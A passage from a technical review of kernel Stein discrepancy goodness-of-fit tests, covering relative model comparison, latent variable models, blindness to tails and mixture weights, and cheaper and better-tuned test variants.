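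KSD also outperformed MMD on a problem in which each distribution is a grid of Gaussian blobs and the models differ only in the shape of the individual blobs. This was largely because both tests used the median distance between points as the kernel's length-scale, which reflects the spacing of the grid and is too large to reveal the shape of a single blob. KSD also uses the score, which carries this local information even when the kernel is wide. Rel-UME, which needs only samples but tunes its length-scale and locations, also had more power than relative MMD in the version of the problem used by Jitkrittum and colleagues. The result is therefore only weak evidence that KSD is better than a well-tuned MMD.

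### Choosing the best of many models

With more than two models, one can pick the model with the lowest estimated discrepancy and test each of the others against it, but doing both on the same data produces too many false rejections, because the chosen model's estimate is low partly by chance. Suppose that two models are equally good. The higher estimate minus the lower is always positive, so after division by its standard error it behaves like the absolute value of a standard normal variable. It exceeds 1.645 in 10% of samples, twice the intended 5%.

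Lim and colleagues proposed two corrections. Their test RelPSI uses all the data both to choose and to test, but adjusts the threshold for the choice:

1. Compute the estimate for every model, along with the covariances between the estimates.
2. Take the model with the lowest estimate as the reference.
3. For each other model, work out the distribution of its difference from the reference given that the reference won. This is a normal distribution truncated to the values compatible with that choice.
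4. Declare the model worse if the difference exceeds the 1 − α quantile of the truncated distribution.

For two models, the threshold at the 5% level rises from 1.645 to 1.96 standard errors. With more models, the threshold also depends on how small the margin was when the reference was chosen as the best fit. The other test, RelMulti, chooses the reference on one part of the data and tests on the rest, so the choice can't bias the result. It then corrects for the number of comparisons.

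RelPSI limits the share of models tied for best that it wrongly declares worse. RelMulti instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of mistakes among the models it declares worse.

Splitting the data reduces power. If the true difference between two models is three standard errors on the full sample, RelPSI detects it about 85% of the time, while RelMulti with an even split detects it about 67% of the time. Lim and colleagues prove that RelPSI is more powerful than RelMulti for two models and a large enough sample. The advantage doesn't always extend to more models. In a simulation with nine equally good models and one worse one, RelMulti found the worse model more often. Ties are common in that problem, and RelPSI has to set a high threshold after a narrow win.

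Lim and colleagues applied both tests to five density models of Chicago crime data, using 7,000 points for training and 2,000 for each of 100 test runs. Three models were mixtures of one, two or five Gaussians. The other two, MADE and MAF, were autoregressive networks that they set up as normalising flows. A lower negative log-likelihood is better.

| Model | RelPSI with KSD: declared worse | Lowest KSD | Negative log-likelihood |
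|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | 42% | 0% | 2.64 |
| Two Gaussians | 28% | 1% | 2.55 |
| Five Gaussians | 2% | 62% | 2.38 |
| MADE | 26% | 1% | 2.53 |
| MAF | 0% | 36% | 2.25 |

RelPSI almost never rejected the five-Gaussian mixture or MAF, so it separated the better models from the worse ones, though with modest power. RelMulti rejected even the single Gaussian in only 22% of runs. It is less clear which of the top two models is better, because MAF had the better likelihood in every run but the mixture had the lower KSD in most of them. Lim and colleagues attribute this to likelihood not penalising complex models, which is doubtful because likelihood on held-out data does penalise overfitting. KSD and likelihood may simply rank the two models differently.

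### Models whose score is itself unknown

Many models describe the data through unobserved (latent) variables z, such as the topics of a document. The density of the data is then p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz, and this integral is often intractable. In that case we cannot evaluate even an unnormalised density f(x), which an ordinary unnormalised model provides, so we cannot compute the score from it either.

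Kanagawa, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021), in *A Kernel Stein Test for Comparing Latent Variable Models*, recover the score as an average. Differentiating under the integral gives

s_p(x) = ∫ ∇p(x|z) p(z) dz / p(x) = ∫ ∇ log p(x|z) · [p(x|z) p(z)/p(x)] dz.

By Bayes' rule, the bracketed term is the posterior density of z given x. The score is therefore the posterior average of ∇ log p(x|z), which is usually easy to compute. For example, if z is standard normal and x given z is N(z, 1), the conditional score is z − x and the posterior mean of z is x/2. The posterior average of the conditional score is then −x/2, which is the score of N(0, 2), the distribution of x.

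The test proceeds as follows:

1. For each data point x_i and each model, run a Markov chain on the latent variables given x_i. Discard the first t steps and keep m draws.
2. Average the conditional score over the draws to estimate the model's score at x_i.
3. Insert the estimated scores into the Stein kernel and compute the U-statistic for each model.
4. Divide the difference between the two U-statistics by its estimated standard error, and compare the result with the normal threshold.

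The noise in the estimated scores doesn't bias the U-statistic if the chains have converged. Each term involves two different data points, whose scores come from separate chains, so the errors are independent and their product averages to zero. The errors still add variance, and Kanagawa and colleagues recommend making m as large as possible. Chains that have not converged cause bias, which must shrink faster than 1/√n for the threshold to be valid.

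KSD thus loses part of its original advantage, since the method again depends on Markov chains. These chains run in the space of the latent variables, which may have far fewer dimensions than the data. In one experiment, the data had 50 dimensions and the latent variables had ten. The models were probabilistic principal component models, in which x is a linear function of z plus Gaussian noise, and each had an error in one entry of the linear map. The exact score is known for these models, and the KSD test had practically the same power when it used a score estimated from 500 draws per data point. Its power reached nearly 100% at moderate sample sizes, while that of relative MMD stayed far lower.

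Another experiment used latent Dirichlet allocation, a model of text in which each document mixes several topics. The documents had 50 words from a vocabulary of 100, with three topics, and differences between neighbouring values replaced the derivatives in the score. A parameter that controls how evenly a document mixes its topics was 0.1 for the data, 1.1 for p_1 and 0.9 for p_2. The table gives the power at a 5% level over 300 trials:

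| Documents | Relative MMD | Relative KSD |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.127 | 0.163 |
| 200 | 0.160 | 0.540 |
| 300 | 0.310 | 0.690 |

The KSD test used 5,000 discarded steps and 500 draws per document, or about 1.65 million steps per model for 300 documents. Kanagawa and colleagues attribute its higher power to its use of the model's structure, which affects MMD only through samples.

The test's level is less reliable when the two models are close. In further simulations, Kanagawa and colleagues made p_1 and p_2 identical or nearly identical. With text models, the test then rejected a true null hypothesis in more than 5% of trials with either of two variance estimates. Identical models would give a difference of exactly zero if their scores were exact, but when the scores are estimated, the difference is pure sampling noise, which the normal threshold can underestimate. Kanagawa and colleagues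 advise checking first that the models differ, for example with a two-sample test on draws from both.

### The discrepancy can decide the winner

In the experiments of Kanagawa and colleagues, one model had the same kind of error as the other, only larger, so that MMD and KSD would agree on the better one. They warn that the two can disagree in general. For a one-dimensional example of disagreement, let the data come from N(0, 1) and let k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2). The table includes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from data to model, E_q log(q(X)/p(X)), which is how much lower the model's average log-likelihood is than the true distribution's.

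| Model | KSD² | MMD² | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(1, 1) | 0.577 | 0.177 | 0.50 |
| N(0, 9) | 0.152 | 0.204 | 0.65 |
| N(0, 1,000,000) | 0.192 | 0.576 | 6.41 |

The shifted model N(1, 1) fits the data better than the wide model N(0, 9) under MMD and KL divergence. But under KSD, the wide model fits much better than the shifted one, and so does a model a thousand times as wide as the data.

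The score differences explain the reversal. For the shifted model, the difference is 1 at every data point, so every pair of points adds to KSD². For the wide model, it is 8x/9, which is small near the centre and has opposite signs on the two sides, so pairs on opposite sides subtract from KSD². Widening the model further brings its score closer to zero, so the difference can't grow beyond x. Changing the length-scale doesn't change the ranking either, because for a Gaussian kernel with length-scale ℓ, the KSD² of N(0, 9) is 0.79/(ℓ² + 2) times that of N(1, 1), which is always less than 40%.

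KSD also applies a different Stein operator for each model, which gives each model its own Stein kernel, so the same data point can contribute very different amounts to the two KSD values. At x = −2, h_p(x, x) is 10 for the shifted model and 1.05 for the wide one. MMD compares both models with the data using the same set of functions, so its two values are distances in one space. The two KSD values are not distances in a common space, but they are comparable as measures of score error, since both average products of score differences over the same data with the same base kernel.

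MMD avoids this difficulty, but its ranking also depends on the kernel. With a length-scale of 10, MMD² is 0.0097 for the shifted model and 0.0038 for the wide one, so the ranking reverses and matches KSD's.

The two tests would still disagree at length-scale 1 with more data. With 2,000 data points, the relative KSD test would find the wide model significantly better in almost every sample, while the relative MMD test, with unlimited model draws, would find the shifted model significantly better in about 94% of samples.

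## What a small kernel Stein discrepancy can miss: tails and separated modes (2017 onwards)

With a suitable kernel, a KSD of zero means that the model and the data distribution are equal. A KSD close to zero does not guarantee that they are similar, because it can also come from a sample spread thinly over a huge region, or from one that has the right clusters but the wrong share of points in each. For many models, a different kernel solves the first problem, but no standard kernel solves the second.

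### Samples that spread out to infinity

Gorham and Mackey (2017), in *Measuring Sample Quality with Kernels*, proved that with a Gaussian kernel in three or more dimensions, the KSD of a sequence of samples can tend to zero even though the samples do not converge weakly to the model. This can happen even when the model is a standard normal distribution. Weak convergence means that, for every bounded continuous function, the average over the sample approaches the average under the model.

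A simple case shows why. Let the data be uniform on a ball of radius R and the model standard normal. Inside the ball the uniform density has a score of zero and the model has the score −x, so the score difference grows with R. But KSD² averages products of score differences over pairs of points, and a Gaussian kernel gives practically no weight to pairs more than a few length-scales apart. The share of pairs that are close enough shrinks like R^(−d), while the products grow only like R². KSD² is therefore proportional to R^(2−d). With a length-scale of 1 and a large R, the values are:

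| Dimension d | KSD² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42R |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.3/R |
| 10 | 3,200/R⁸ |

In three dimensions a ball of radius 100 has a KSD² of 0.023, the same as normal data whose mean is off by 0.34.

Gorham and Mackey's proof uses n points that lie at least 2 log n apart and within 2n^(1/d) log n of the origin. At such distances the Stein kernel between different points is almost zero, so the V-statistic is approximately the sum of (‖x_i‖² + d)/n² over the points. This sum is at most about 4n^(2/d−1) log² n, which tends to zero when d is at least three. In their experiments, KSD fell towards zero along such a sequence with both a Gaussian and a Matérn kernel, and fell faster in higher dimensions. The theorem applies to any kernel that, together with its derivatives, decays faster than r^(−2d/(d−2)) with the distance r. This rate is r^(−6) in three dimensions and approaches r^(−2) as the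 dimension grows.

The inverse multi-quadric kernel, (ℓ² + ‖x − y‖²)^(−β) with β between 0 and 1, fixes this because it decays slowly enough for distant pairs to contribute to the discrepancy. For the ball in three dimensions, with β = 1/2 and ℓ = 1, KSD² is about 0.17R, so at radius R = 100 it is 17 instead of 0.023. More generally, this kernel allows functions T_p g that grow without limit far from the centre, so their average is large over a sample with too many distant points.

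Gorham and Mackey proved that, with this kernel, a sequence of distributions whose KSD tends to zero converges weakly to the model, under two conditions on the model. The score must change at a bounded rate, and the model must be distantly dissipative: for any two points far enough apart, the scores pull them together at a rate proportional to their distance. Gaussian mixtures with a common covariance meet both conditions, as do the posteriors of logistic regressions with Gaussian priors. For models that meet these conditions, the same result holds with the Gaussian kernel in one dimension, or in any dimension if no probability escapes to infinity along the sequence.

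They tried the kernel on two approximate samplers for a logistic regression with 51 parameters. One sampler took 0.0017 seconds per draw and the other took 0.0019. The faster one had a clearly higher KSD, and comparison with a long run of a trusted sampler confirmed that it was less accurate. Computing the KSD for 50,000 draws took up to 400 seconds on 16 cores. The kernel also restored the power that the Gaussian kernel had lost in the 25-dimensional normality test.

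### Which models the guarantees cover

The guarantee fails for models with heavy tails. If the score is bounded, as for a Cauchy or Student's t model, and the kernel vanishes at infinity, every function T_p g also vanishes at infinity, so distant points contribute almost nothing. KSD then tends to zero for data spread uniformly over an ever wider interval, even in one dimension, whether the kernel is Gaussian or inverse multi-quadric.

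Between these extremes, the allowed exponent β depends on how fast the model's tails decay. In *Targeted Separation and Convergence with Kernel Discrepancies*, Barp, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) replaced distant dissipativity with a weaker condition. As Liu and colleagues restate the theorem in their monograph, it requires 0 < β < a − 1 for a model whose log density falls like −‖x‖^a in the tails. Gaussian tails have a = 2, so any β between 0 and 1 is allowed. For a = 1.5, β must be below 0.5, which excludes the common choice β = 1/2. For exponential tails, where a = 1, no β satisfies the requirement.

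Barp and colleagues also proved that a KSD of zero implies equality under much wider conditions. The 2016 theorems required the data distribution to have a smooth density, which excluded discrete data and densities with jumps. The new result covers every data distribution, provided the score of the model is continuous and grows no faster than an exponential of the square roots of the coordinates. It holds for the usual kernels, including the Gaussian, and covers Cauchy data with a normal model, a case the theorem of Chwialkowski and colleagues left out. Given enough data, a KSD test rejects any fixed distribution with a positive KSD, so the result extends the range of errors the test is known to find.

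KSD can also fail to tend to zero when samples converge weakly to the model. Suppose n − 1 points represent a standard normal model perfectly and one more point lies at distance n. That point has a weight of 1/n, which tends to zero, so the sample still converges weakly. Yet its diagonal term adds (n² + 1)/n², or about 1, to the V-statistic. Barp and colleagues removed this effect by multiplying the base kernel by factors that decrease away from a chosen origin, which keeps the Stein kernel bounded. Their KSDs were the first known to tend to zero exactly when the samples converge weakly to the model. The user must choose a sensible origin, because the kernel no longer depends only on x − y.

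### The score near one mode does not depend on the weight of another

Gaussian mixtures with a common covariance satisfy all these conditions, so KSD with an inverse multi-quadric kernel is guaranteed to control convergence to them. Gorham and Mackey confirmed this for a mixture with modes at −1.5 and 1.5. KSD fell like n^(−0.51) for n draws from the mixture but stayed well above zero for draws from only one component. When the modes are further apart, the guarantee can become useless in practice. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) reports a Markov chain run on a Gaussian mixture and concludes that in unfavourable cases KSD controls convergence only loosely.

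*Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) had already described the same problem in score matching. If the data fall into two disconnected regions, score matching compares the slopes of the log densities within each region, so its value is the same however the model divides the probability between them. *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions* (Wenliang and Kanagawa, 2020) showed that KSD has the same problem.

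As in any latent variable model, the score of a mixture at x is a posterior average of the component scores, each weighted by the probability that a point at x came from that component. Near an isolated mode, this probability is practically one for the local component, whatever its weight in the mixture, so the mixture's score there is practically the score of that component alone.

*Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* (Zhang, Barber and colleagues, 2022) considers the Fisher divergence for an example with two modes, at −5 and 5, each with unit variance. If the data have weights 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right, and the model has these reversed, 60% of the probability is in the wrong mode.

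| x | Density of the data | Size of the score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 |
| 0.3 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.0035 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5 | 0.32 | 7 × 10⁻²¹ |

The scores differ noticeably only in the gap between the modes, where there are almost no data. About one data point in 800,000 falls between −0.3 and 0.3. For the kernel k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2), KSD² is 4 × 10⁻¹¹, while MMD² is 0.42.

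Changing the kernel does not help, because the average size of the score difference over the data is only 6.6 × 10⁻⁶. For any kernel with values of at most one, KSD² is therefore at most the square of that average, 4.4 × 10⁻¹¹. Wenliang and Kanagawa computed the function that attains the supremum in KSD for Gaussian and inverse multi-quadric kernels with length-scales from 0.5 to 10, and found that it was almost zero everywhere in each case.

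A missing mode is just as hard to detect. In one example, the data came from a single component, while the model placed 99.9% of its probability in another component far away. The reported value of half the Fisher divergence was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.

Counting points would reveal the wrong weights in the example with modes at −5 and 5. Of 20 data points, about four would lie to the left of zero, where the model predicts 16. But the weights of an unnormalised model are integrals of f over separate regions, divided by Z, and are usually unknown. The values of f do contain relevant information, since f(−5) is four times f(5) in this example, but KSD uses only the gradient of log f at the data points. Recovering the ratio from this gradient would require integrating it across the gap between the modes, where there are no data points.

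The MMD of 0.42 assumes draws from the model with the correct mode weights, which may not be obtainable. The model's density is about 200,000 times lower at zero than at its higher peak, so Markov chains started at the data points would rarely cross between the modes. Their draws would keep the data's weights, and MMD would not detect the error either.

### Why consistency does not help

In the example KSD is positive, so the power of the test tends to one as the sample grows, but the sample size required is impractically large. The U-statistic computed from n data points has a standard deviation of about 1.2/n, which at 10,000 points is three million times the true KSD². The estimate would on average reach the rejection threshold only with about 60 billion points, and the standard test evaluates the Stein kernel at every pair of them.

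The required sample size grows roughly like exp(Δ²/4), where Δ is the distance between two modes of unit variance. In *Using Perturbation to Improve Goodness-of-Fit Tests based on Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, Liu, Duncan and Gandy proved a similar result for data drawn from one component of a two-component model. If Δ increases and the sample size n grows more slowly than exp(Δ²/64), the test's power falls to its significance level. This rate is very conservative, since exp(Δ²/64) is only about 5 at Δ = 10. In their simulations with 1,000 points, an inverse multi-quadric kernel and equal weights in the model, the KSD test had practically no power once Δ reached 6. Two variants of the test did no better.

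This is consistent with the convergence theorems, which fix the model and let the sample change. They bound the distance between sample and model by a function of the Stein discrepancy, but the constants in the bound depend on the model. Wenliang and Kanagawa point out that these constants can grow exponentially with the distance between modes, because they depend on how fast a Langevin process travels from one mode to the other. When the constants are that large, the bound allows a large distance between sample and model even if the KSD is small.

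### Moving the data between modes

One remedy, from Liu, Duncan and Gandy, makes the test use the values of f again. Before computing KSD, it moves the data at random in a way that leaves the model's distribution unchanged. If the model is right, the moved sample still follows it, and the test keeps its level in large samples. If the mode weights are wrong, the moves can turn that error into a distortion inside each mode, which KSD can detect.

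1. Run an optimiser on −log f from many starting points to find the modes of the model and the shape of the density around each.
2. For each data point x, pick two modes μ_i and μ_j at random and propose a jump. If the modes have the same shape, the proposal is x′ = x + θ(μ_j − μ_i), where θ is a number close to one.
3. Accept the jump with probability min(1, f(x′)/f(x)). Otherwise leave the point where it is. (Modes of different shapes require a rescaling of x and a correction factor in this probability.)
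4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Compute the KSD statistic from the moved points, add the ordinary KSD statistic, and find the threshold by bootstrap.

Z cancels in f(x′)/f(x), but the relative height of the modes does not.

With θ = 1, points in the example would jump exactly from one mode to the other until the weights matched the model, so the test would miss that the original sample's weights were wrong. With θ = 0.9, a jump covers 9 units instead of 10 and lands off-centre, so acceptance depends on where in the mode a point lies. After many moves, the score difference at each mode is about 0.58 instead of 7 × 10⁻²¹, and KSD² is about 0.1.

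Liu, Duncan and Gandy use 51 values of θ between 0.5 and 1.5. One version of their test sums the statistics over all of them, and the other uses part of the data to select the best value. For a model with modes at 0 and 6 and samples of 1,000 points, both versions had almost perfect power when the weights were clearly wrong. The ordinary KSD test rejected about 5% of the time regardless of the weights.

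They also tested draws from a posterior distribution for the unknown locations of four sensors. The draws came from a poorly tuned sampler that had visibly missed some modes. The version that selects θ rejected them in eight of ten runs, while the ordinary KSD test and the version that adds up all the values never did.

The method depends on finding the modes, including any that contain no data. Liu, Duncan and Gandy warn that this can be extremely difficult and computationally demanding in high dimensions. The jumps suit modes with roughly elliptical contours and may work poorly for more complicated shapes.

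### Filling the gap with a common distribution

Zhang and colleagues connect the modes instead. They mix both distributions with the same broad density m:

p̃ = b p + (1 − b) m and q̃ = b q + (1 − b) m, with 0 < b < 1,

and compare the scores of p̃ and q̃. For the modes at −5 and 5 they take b = 0.5 and a normal m with mean zero and standard deviation 3. At x = −3, where the mixed data have a density of 0.046, the two scores now differ by about 0.5. The resulting Fisher divergence is smallest when the model has the correct weights.

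Mixing also helps when the data and the model occupy the same disconnected regions, with no probability in between. Zhang and colleagues prove that the Fisher divergence can then be exactly zero even if the data and the model weight the regions differently. More data cannot fix this, but adding m does, because it connects the regions.

The score of p̃(x) = b f(x)/Z + (1 − b)m(x) depends on Z, because Z affects the balance between the two terms. The method therefore cannot be applied directly to test an unnormalised model. For training, Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting an energy-based model to the mixed data, estimating its normalising constant once at the end, and subtracting m. On four Gaussian clusters with weights from 0.1 to 0.4, their procedure reduced the KL divergence from the data to the model from 3.52 to 0.17. On three concentric circles, the divergence fell from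 0.22 to 0.01. Both problems were two-dimensional, so they could compute the constant by numerical integration.

Wenliang and Kanagawa tried adding noise to the data and compensating by raising the model density to a power below one, which only multiplies its score by that power. This made KSD more sensitive to the weights but still did not identify them reliably. The adjusted discrepancy also cannot distinguish two normal distributions that differ only in variance.

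### When added noise restores the weights

Adding independent Gaussian noise to every data point blurs each component but leaves its weight unchanged. If the noise is wide enough for the components to overlap, the score of the blurred distribution depends on these weights where data are plentiful.

Energy discrepancy, which Schröder and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this effect to train models without scores. Let X_t be a data point plus noise of variance t, and let f_t be f blurred by the same noise. The loss is

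E [log f_t(X_t) − log f(X)].

Multiplying f by a constant does not change it. It exceeds its lowest possible value by KL(q, p) − KL(q_t, p_t), where KL(q, p) is the KL divergence from data to model and q_t and p_t are the blurred distributions. This excess is also half the integral of the Fisher divergence over all noise variances from 0 to t. For the modes at −5 and 5, with the weights of the model reversed, the values are:

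| Standard deviation of the noise | Fisher divergence after blurring | Excess energy discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00002 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0006 |
| 2.8 | 0.047 | 0.13 |
| 4.9 | 0.021 | 0.39 |

As the noise widens further, the excess approaches 0.83, the full KL divergence. But f_t then approaches Z times the density of the noise, so computing it becomes as hard as computing Z. With narrow noise, f_t is easier to estimate, but the weights hardly affect the loss. Like score matching, energy discrepancy can rank models, but its value for a perfect fit is unknown. OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, list energy discrepancy among methods that often need heavy computation or delicate tuning.

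The Fisher divergence in the table is largest at an intermediate noise level, and two papers from 2026 explain why the level matters. In *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) study diffusion models, which learn scores at many noise levels. For each wrong weight, they divide the score-matching loss, averaged across noise levels, by the squared error in the weight. They call the smallest such ratio the sensitivity index, so the squared error is at most the loss divided by the index. For Gaussian mixtures in any dimension, they prove a lower bound on the index, which means that a small loss implies accurate weights. The index also depends on the noise schedule, and a poor schedule can make the model exaggerate some modes.

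No single noise level works for every model. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) notes that at any fixed level, moving the components further apart can make the score insensitive to their weights again. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 works well for modes at −5 and 5. The same noise would leave modes at −20 and 20 as isolated as unit-variance modes at −6.7 and 6.7.

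These results do not fix the KSD test of a given unnormalised model. The test needs the model's blurred score, and to get it the analyst has to integrate f over the noise. A diffusion model avoids this integral because it learns the blurred scores from blurred data.

A diffusion model can also generate samples with the right weights while its energy function, fitted by score matching at low noise, has the modes at the wrong relative heights. The samples start at high noise, where the scores are sensitive to the weights, and keep roughly the same proportions as the noise decreases. OuYang and colleagues address this by also training the energies to classify which noise level a point came from. The classifier compares densities instead of slopes, so it depends on the weights. Suppose in the example that half the points have no noise and half have noise with a standard deviation of 4.9. A point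 at −5 then has a 76% chance of being noiseless under the true weights, and 83% under the reversed ones. Classification alone does not determine the densities, because multiplying the densities at all levels by the same suitable function of x leaves the probabilities unchanged. OuYang and colleagues prove that adding the score-matching loss removes this ambiguity.

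## Making the tests cheaper and more powerful (2017 onwards)

The KSD tests of 2016 evaluate the Stein kernel at every pair of data points, and their power depends on a length-scale that analysts usually set by a rule of thumb. Later work reduced the computation and found better ways to choose the kernel. Most of the improvements in power also apply to MMD.

### Testing at a few locations

*A Linear-Time Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Test* (Jitkrittum, Xu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the finite-set Stein discrepancy (FSSD), which some of the relative tests use. FSSD is based on the Stein witness function g, the unnormalised function that attains the supremum in KSD. If the model is right, g is zero everywhere. KSD is the norm of g in the RKHS, and estimating it requires all pairs of points. FSSD instead uses only the values of g at J test locations v_1, ..., v_J.

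Even one location, drawn at random from a density, is enough in principle to detect a difference between the model and the data, because the Gaussian kernel makes each component of g analytic (equal to a power series around every point). An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of volume zero, and a random location avoids that set with probability one. The test's power still depends heavily on where the location falls. For example, if the model is N(0, 1) and the data follow a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, g is an odd function, so g(0) = 0 and a location close to 0 gives a test with hardly any power.

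The statistic is cheap because each data point enters through only dJ numbers. Let τ(x) be the vector of all entries of s_p(x) k(x, v_j) + ∇k(x, v_j), divided by √(dJ). The U-statistic is then

(‖Σ_i τ(x_i)‖² − Σ_i ‖τ(x_i)‖²)/(n(n − 1)),

which takes one pass through the data. Under a correct model, n times this statistic converges to a weighted sum of dJ terms Z_i² − 1. The weights are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of τ under the model. Jitkrittum and colleagues estimate that matrix from the data, so they need no model draws. If the model is right, the data follow it and the estimate is sound. If it is wrong, the threshold still settles at a constant while n times the statistic grows without limit.

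For large n the power of the test is approximately

Φ(√n FSSD²/σ − r/(√n σ)),

where r is the threshold and σ/√n is the standard deviation of the estimate under the wrong model. The first term grows with n and the second shrinks, so the best locations and length-scale are those that maximise FSSD²/σ. Jitkrittum and colleagues estimate this ratio on part of the data, increase it by gradient ascent, and test on the rest. The search can stop at a local maximum. They also proved that for a normal model and data with a shifted mean, a single well-placed location is enough to beat the linear-time KSD estimate of 2016. The logarithm of the p-value falls more than twice as fast as n grows, whatever length-scale the older test uses.

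Jitkrittum and colleagues used five locations in their experiments and tuned on 20% of the data. In one experiment, the model was a standard normal distribution in d dimensions and the data were 1,000 draws of independent Laplace variables with matching mean and variance. Tuned FSSD had high power, FSSD with random locations had little, and KSD lost power quickly as d increased. The researchers explain that KSD loses power because it measures the witness function over the whole space, including the large regions where the two distributions barely differ.

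On a restricted Boltzmann machine with 50 visible and 40 hidden units, tuned FSSD matched KSD at every level of noise in the matrix B. Tuned two-sample tests, including MMD, did far worse when the noise was small. When the noise affected only one entry of B, the two-sample tests failed even with large samples. KSD had somewhat more power than FSSD with large samples, but took far longer to run.

The tuned locations can also show where a model fits poorly. Jitkrittum and colleagues fitted Gaussian mixtures to 5,500 of the 11,957 robberies that the Chicago police recorded in 2016, then used a second sample of the same size to search for the location with the highest ratio. For a two-component mixture, the ratio was high in the right-hand tail of the map. The robberies stop abruptly there, following the city's geography, and Gaussian tails cannot reproduce such an edge. A ten-component mixture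 reduced this mismatch but still fitted poorly on the left. A test at the best location rejected both models. The ratio is highest where a difference is easiest to detect, which need not be where the model is most wrong.

### Projecting onto a subset of the data

FSSD replaces KSD with a different statistic. Nyström approximation keeps KSD and shortens the calculation. Its starting point is that the V-statistic is the squared length of the average function (1/n) Σ_i h_p(·, x_i) in the RKHS of the Stein kernel. The method picks m of the n data points at random, z_1, ..., z_m, and projects this average onto the weighted sums of h_p(·, z_1), ..., h_p(·, z_m). The squared length of the projection is

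βᵀ G⁻¹ β, with β_j = (1/n) Σ_i h_p(z_j, x_i),

where G is the m × m matrix of values h_p(z_i, z_j). (If G has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.)

For the sample {1, 2, 3} and the model N(0, 1), the exact V-statistic was 2.58. Projecting onto the point 3 alone gives 1.73, and projecting onto 2 and 3 gives 2.37. A projection cannot lengthen a vector, so the approximation never exceeds the exact value. The bootstrap values shrink too, because the test projects the randomly signed average in the same way.

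Computation time scales as mn + m³ instead of n², both for the statistic and for each bootstrap repetition. With 10,000 data points and m = 100, the test uses a million Stein kernel values instead of 100 million. The approximation saves time for large samples as long as m grows more slowly than n^(2/3).

Kalinke, Szabó and Sriperumbudur (2026), in *Nyström Kernel Stein Discrepancy Tests*, proved that this test keeps its level in large samples and can detect differences as small as the full KSD test can, up to a constant factor. The result requires the Stein kernel to have light tails under the data and the number of Nyström points, m, to be large enough. The required m depends on how fast the weights c_j in the null distribution of the KSD estimate fall. If they fall exponentially, m has to grow faster than √n (log n)². If they fall no faster than about 1/j², the required m is so large that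 the approximation saves no computation.

Kalinke and colleagues used fewer points in their experiments than the theorem requires. When testing for uniformity on a circle and a sphere, they set m = √n, and the approximate test had about the same power as the full test and ran orders of magnitude faster. When testing whether random curves follow Brownian motion, they set m = 4√n. With 200 curves, the approximate test took about half as long as the full test and had similar power.

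### The median heuristic

These improvements don't help if the kernel is poorly suited to detecting the difference between model and data. The length-scale is usually set to the median distance between data points (the median heuristic), which doesn't take into account how the model differs from the data.

A kernel as wide as the typical distance between data points can be too wide. For the normal density with ripples, p(x)(1 + sin 5x), that distance is about 1, but the ripples repeat every 1.26 units and so need a much narrower kernel. The table gives the average estimate divided by its standard deviation under a correct model. The model is N(0, 1), the kernel is Gaussian, and each estimate uses 500 data points, plus 500 model draws for MMD.

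| Data | Statistic | Length-scale 1 | Length-scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripples | MMD² | 0.05 | 28 |
| Ripples | KSD² | 0.6 | 54 |
| Mean shifted by 0.2 | MMD² | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Mean shifted by 0.2 | KSD² | 7.8 | 0.3 |

At the median length-scale, both tests almost never detect the ripples. With the narrow kernel, they detect the ripples easily but lose most of their power against a shifted mean. No single length-scale works well for both problems, and the analyst does not know in advance which problem will arise.

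### Choosing the kernel on held-out data

One solution is to tune the kernel as FSSD tunes its locations. The analyst splits the data (and, for MMD, the model samples), uses one part to find the kernel with the highest ratio of estimated discrepancy to its standard deviation, and tests on the other part. A grid search is enough for a single length-scale.

The same ratio can be used to train a deep kernel, k(φ(x), φ(y)), in which a neural network φ turns each point into features and an ordinary kernel compares them. The kernel that Wei and colleagues trained on photographs was of this type.

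Choosing the kernel and testing on the same data would favour kernels that give a high value by chance, so the test would reject correct models too often. For MMD, repeating the choice inside every permutation would fix this but require training the network hundreds of times. Splitting the data between choosing and testing is simpler but reduces power. The standard deviation under a correct model is proportional to 1/n, so testing on half the data halves every figure in the table above. For the shifted mean, the figure for MMD with length-scale 1 drops from 5.0 to 2.5.

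### Combining many length-scales

Two tests by Schrab and colleagues, MMDAgg and KSDAgg, avoid splitting the data. They run the test at many length-scales on all the data and reject if any result is significant. But if each length-scale were tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false rejection could be far above 5%.

A simple correction compares each statistic with its 1 − α/L quantile. This guarantees the level but is stricter than necessary, because statistics at neighbouring length-scales tend to be large in the same samples. A sharper correction finds the thresholds by simulation:

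1. Choose L length-scales, for example multiples of the median distance, and compute the statistic at each.
2. Draw many sets of random signs. Apply each set at every length-scale, so that the simulated values have the same correlations as the statistics.
3. For a trial level u, set the threshold at each length-scale to the 1 − u quantile of its simulated values.
4. Draw a second batch of sign sets, and find the share of them for which at least one simulated value exceeds its threshold.
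5. Adjust u until it is as large as possible while that share is at most α.
6. Reject the model if any of the observed statistics exceeds its threshold at this u.

The final u is typically between α/L and α, and gets closer to α as the statistics become more similar. For MMD, permutations of the pooled sample can replace the random signs. The procedure takes L times as much computation as a single test.

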